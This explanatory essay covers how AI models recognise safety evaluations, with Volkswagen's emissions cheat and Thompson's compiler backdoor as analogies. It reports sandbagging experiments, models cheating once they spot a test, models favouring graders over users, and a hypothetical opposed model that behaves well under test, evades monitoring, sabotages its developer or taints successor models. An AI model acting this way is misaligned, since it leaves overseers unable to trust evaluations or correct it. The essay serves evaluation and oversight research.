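The cars' software could recognise the official test. It monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In the laboratory, a car stands on rollers and follows a published sequence of speeds, and nobody needs to steer. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional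 Research Service, reports that nearly half a million cars in the United States were affected.

More laboratory tests would not have helped, because any failure rate from them would have applied only in laboratories. The road tests worked because they lacked the signs that the software looked for. The engineers also did not need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars. Even so, 16 months passed between their report and the violation notice of September 2015, during which Volkswagen blamed technical problems. The US Environmental Protection Agency then added checks designed to catch such software.

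### Thompson's compiler

Someone who had read the Volkswagen software could have found the trick, and researchers who analysed it later did. But Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had explained in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how to hide a trick from people who read the source code. His method uses the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run:

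1. Alter the compiler so that, when it translates the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account. The login program's source code stays clean, but the alteration is visible in the compiler's own source code.
2. Alter the compiler again so that, when it translates a compiler, it adds both alterations to the result.
3. Translate this altered compiler and install the result as the official version.
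4. Delete both alterations from the compiler's source code.

All the source code is now clean. But anyone who translates the compiler's source with the installed compiler gets another compiler with both alterations, which will add the secret password to the next login program it translates.

David A. Wheeler later developed a way to detect such an alteration. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's clean source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the final program, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler. The two should match if both come from the same source code and compilation always gives the same output. The test depends on the unrelated compiler being free of the same alteration.

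### Back doors in the Common Criteria

A back door is a hidden way around a product's protections. Common Criteria evaluators guard against back doors partly by checking how the developer works. From EAL3 upwards, the developer must describe how it protects the development site, including who can enter, who can change the product and how it selects staff. Evaluators usually visit the site to see whether staff follow these rules. For example, they might ask a programmer to show how a change gets approved.

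From EAL4 up, the evaluators also examine source code and check that the developer has documented its compiler and the settings it used. At EAL6 and EAL7, the person who accepts a change into the product cannot be the person who wrote it. The 2022 edition added optional requirements for showing that the product came from the recorded source code, which Graydon and Kelly had found missing from an earlier edition.

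These measures work best when the company is honest and an employee is not. A programmer who adds a secret password has to get it past a colleague, the version records and perhaps an evaluator who compares the code with the design. The measures work less well against a dishonest company, which writes the security target and is unlikely to include itself as a threat. It can also prepare its site for the evaluators' visit and train its staff to give the right answers.

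Reviewing source code also works only if a reader can tell from the code what the product will do. An evaluator who finds a line in the hospital program that accepts "letmein99" as a password for every account can see that it is a back door. A language model's behaviour depends instead on billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically, and nobody can read through them and find a rule such as "behave well during tests". People can read the program that runs the training, but it could look the same whether the model turned out honest or deceptive. Wheeler's comparison would not help either, because two training runs normally produce different numbers even when nobody has tampered with them.

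### Can AI models recognise tests?

Researchers measure evaluation awareness by asking a model directly whether it is being tested, or by looking for unprompted signs that it has noticed a test. Direct questions show whether the model can recognise a test, but not whether it would consider the possibility during ordinary work or act on it.

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, from ordinary chats to long programming sessions. After each transcript, they asked a model up to five direct questions, such as whether the conversation arose from a real need. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

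The researchers summarised the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

| Measurement | Asked about tests? | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needham and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Nine leading models | AUROC up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on tasks where the model acted as an agent |
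| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | 12 models | AUROC from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Apollo Research, 2025 | No | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The model's written reasoning mentioned evaluation in up to a third of runs |
| Anthropic, 2025 | No | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Spoken-of awareness rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training |

In the 2026 results, the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the highest score in its family. All three companies have since released stronger models, which can probably recognise tests even better.

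The exact scores depend on how the researchers built the test. Every model they checked was more likely to judge a transcript to be real use if a Claude model had written it. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The real-use transcripts came from public collections, which may differ from what a company's customers send. These problems could change the models' ranking, but they are too small to suggest that the models were guessing.

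The unprompted figures are probably too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that models which do not reason in writing before they answer mentioned evaluation less than 1% of the time, though they may have noticed it more often. Mentioning a test is not evidence of deception, because a model that does so may still behave exactly as it would outside a test.

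Models that recognise an evaluation can also influence its result. Li and colleagues cite cases in which models cheated by exploiting their knowledge that a task was an evaluation. A safe model can even look worse than it is if it does something harmful in a simulation because it realises that nobody will get hurt.

### Deliberate underperformance

Most experiments on sandbagging tell the model to underperform. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which is sceptical of much research on scheming, describes the work that introduced the term. The researchers instructed a model to answer incorrectly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it did. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), researchers warned the model that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent and told it to get as many answers wrong as possible. Such experiments establish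 that models can fail selectively when researchers tell them to.

An experiment by Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research in 2024 came closer to spontaneous sandbagging, although the researchers still supplied both the goal and the reason to underperform. Models had the goal of advancing mathematical research and learned that they would not be deployed if they got more than half of the answers right, but nobody told them to fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%, and models sometimes explained in their reasoning why they needed to underperform.

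A prompt that gives a model a reason to underperform can work even if nobody has trained the model to deceive. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used an automated search to find wording that made models underperform. This wording caused far more sandbagging than any single hand-written prompt, and wording found on simple arithmetic tasks also worked on complex reasoning tasks.

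Ordinary evaluations provide less evidence of sandbagging. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers identified cases of sandbagging or scheming by reading models' written reasoning, but it does not give a number. It is therefore reasonable to think that models sometimes sandbag without being asked to, but not to estimate how often from experiments that asked them to.

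One way to detect sandbagging comes from psychologists who test people suspected of faking memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four choices each will get about 25 right. A score of 10 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, so someone who scores 10 probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models told to underperform, but the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E for 31.8% of its answers and option F for 26.1%.

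Testers could easily notice that pattern. A more capable model might instead make the mistakes an honest but weaker model would make, so its score would look unremarkable.

### How much a pass is worth

We can calculate how much recognition weakens a test. Suppose that a safe model passes 95% of the time. A model opposed to its developers passes 20% of the time if it does not recognise the test, and 95% if it does. Let q be the share of tests that the opposed model recognises. Its overall chance of passing is

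P(pass | opposed) = 0.20 × (1 − q) + 0.95 × q

The likelihood ratio, which is the safe model's chance of passing divided by the opposed model's, measures how strongly a pass favours the safe model. In this example, the safe model passes 95% of tests, and the opposed model passes 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise and 95% of those it does. If the opposed model never recognises a test, the ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. If it recognises 80% of tests, it passes 80% overall (0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.95), and the ratio falls to 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2.

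| Share of tests recognised | Opposed model's chance of passing | How strongly a pass favours safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4.75 to 1 |
| 30% | 42.5% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 50% | 57.5% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 80% | 80% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 100% | 95% | 1 to 1 |

A manager who was 90% sure that the model was safe should be about 98% sure after it passes a test that it could not have recognised as a test. If the model had an 80% chance of recognising the test, the same pass should raise the manager's confidence only to about 91%.

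Running more tests may not solve the problem. If an opposed model had an independent 80% chance of recognising each test, ten passes would favour safety by about 5.6 to 1. But tests from one laboratory often share a format, so a model that recognises one may recognise them all. An opposed model that recognises the whole set passes as often as a safe one, so if there is an 80% chance of this, no number of passes can favour safety by more than 1.25 to 1.

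A failure is still more informative than a pass. If the opposed model recognises 80% of tests, it fails 20% of the time, while the safe model fails 5% of the time, so a failure is four times as likely if the model is opposed. Testers should therefore investigate even a single failure carefully, however many passes came before it.

All these numbers are invented. An AUROC of 0.89 does not mean that a model recognises 89% of tests, because the share it recognises depends on how certain it has to be before it treats a situation as a test. An opposed model trying to avoid exposure might misbehave only when it was nearly certain that nobody was testing it. It would then pass almost every test, but it would also have to behave well in any real work that resembled a test. Realistic tests can therefore restrain such a model even if they fail to expose it.

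### More realistic tests

Testers can build tests from real conversations. Researchers at OpenAI take a conversation with an existing model, delete its last reply and have a new model write a replacement. The request is real, so it lacks many of the usual signs of a test. But Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages of such conversations and still found traces of the original model. A new model might notice that the earlier replies do not sound like its own.

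Testers also have difficulty making a dangerous opportunity look realistic without creating a real one. Volkswagen's cars emitted too much on every ordinary drive, so a few trips were enough to expose them. A model that would sabotage its developer only once, when the stakes were high, could behave well on millions of ordinary tasks, so testers would have to simulate that rare opportunity. But an apparent chance to steal a company's most valuable model is likely to look suspicious.

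Monitoring a model in real use avoids the need to make a test look like real use. However, the company may discover a problem only after it has caused harm, and a model that can recognise tests may also recognise monitoring.

### Evidence from inside the model

A model may recognise a test without saying so, but its internal activity may reveal this. Researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that uses this activity to estimate whether the model is treating its situation as a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness*, by Nguyen and colleagues, reports finding this information in the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Others, including Anthropic, have altered the activity associated with awareness, and the models' behaviour on safety tests changed. This is strong evidence that recognition can affect test results.

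Testers could use the same method to make a model less aware of being tested and then repeat the test. In the example above, reducing recognition from 80% to 30% would raise the value of a pass from about 1.2:1 to about 2.2:1. But the change might damage other abilities or leave some awareness intact, and testers cannot easily check this because they have no independent record of what the model believes. A probe trained on obvious tests may also miss the subtler recognition that matters most. Outside testers cannot use these methods on a closed model unless its developer gives them access.

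Researchers have also tried adding random noise to a model's internal numbers. The noise normally lowers a model's scores, but it can raise those of a sandbagging model by disrupting whatever makes it underperform. An improvement therefore suggests sandbagging. If scores don't improve, the model may be honest, or the noise may not have disrupted the mechanism that makes it underperform.

### Records of training

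Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and evaluators can compare them to see when a behaviour appeared. Tests of the finished model alone could not have revealed, for example, the rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness from 20% to 80%. If a model's safety scores improved only as it learned to recognise tests, the improvement would deserve little trust.

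Training records can also show which behaviour the training rewarded. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, in Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning went on. Such training could plausibly produce a model that behaves well when it expects to be graded. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the published alignment tests.

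Reading the records of a training run is a far larger job than visiting a smartcard factory, because a run produces far more transcripts than people can read. Evaluators therefore need other AI models to search them, and those models may have the same faults as the one under examination. Developers also use models to write training code and to judge the answers of successor models. A model that tampered with this work could pass its faults on to its successors, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor, and later inspectors might find nothing wrong in the code.

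### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2025 OpenAI reviewed and approved its outside testers' reports before publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR see much more than outside evaluators used to see, including their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning. But *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's August report for METR, used only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it did not ask for any redactions.

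The agents' break-in at Hugging Face strengthened the case for more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the incident, because it began much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and cites evaluation awareness as another reason not to rely on tests of the finished model.

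In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a six-person METR team and compared its members to the examiners regulators station in large banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside OpenAI.

| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, using internal tools | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require some redactions |
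| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether training encourages models to subvert oversight, whether they have tried, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
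| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

This access helps because not all of the evidence then depends on a model failing to recognise a test. METR can sample checkpoints and monitoring records from OpenAI's training run and choose what to look for in them. Apollo Research can look for attempts at subversion in real internal use. An opposed model would have to leave no sign in any of these places, which is harder than passing a test it has recognised.

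The assessors still have less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that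 its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Even when evaluators have good access, the public may not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which evidence was missing. Readers can judge METR's record and independence, but they cannot check its reasoning on the most important points.

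Some secrecy is reasonable, as it is for the detailed reports on smartcards. The companies could compensate by letting a second evaluator see the redacted evidence and publish whether it agrees. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is useful but keeps the check within OpenAI's own structure. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when deciding what to develop. The engineers in West Virginia could test Volkswagen's claims without its help, but nobody can independently test a model that exists only on its developer's computers, so the developer still decides how thoroughly others can examine it.
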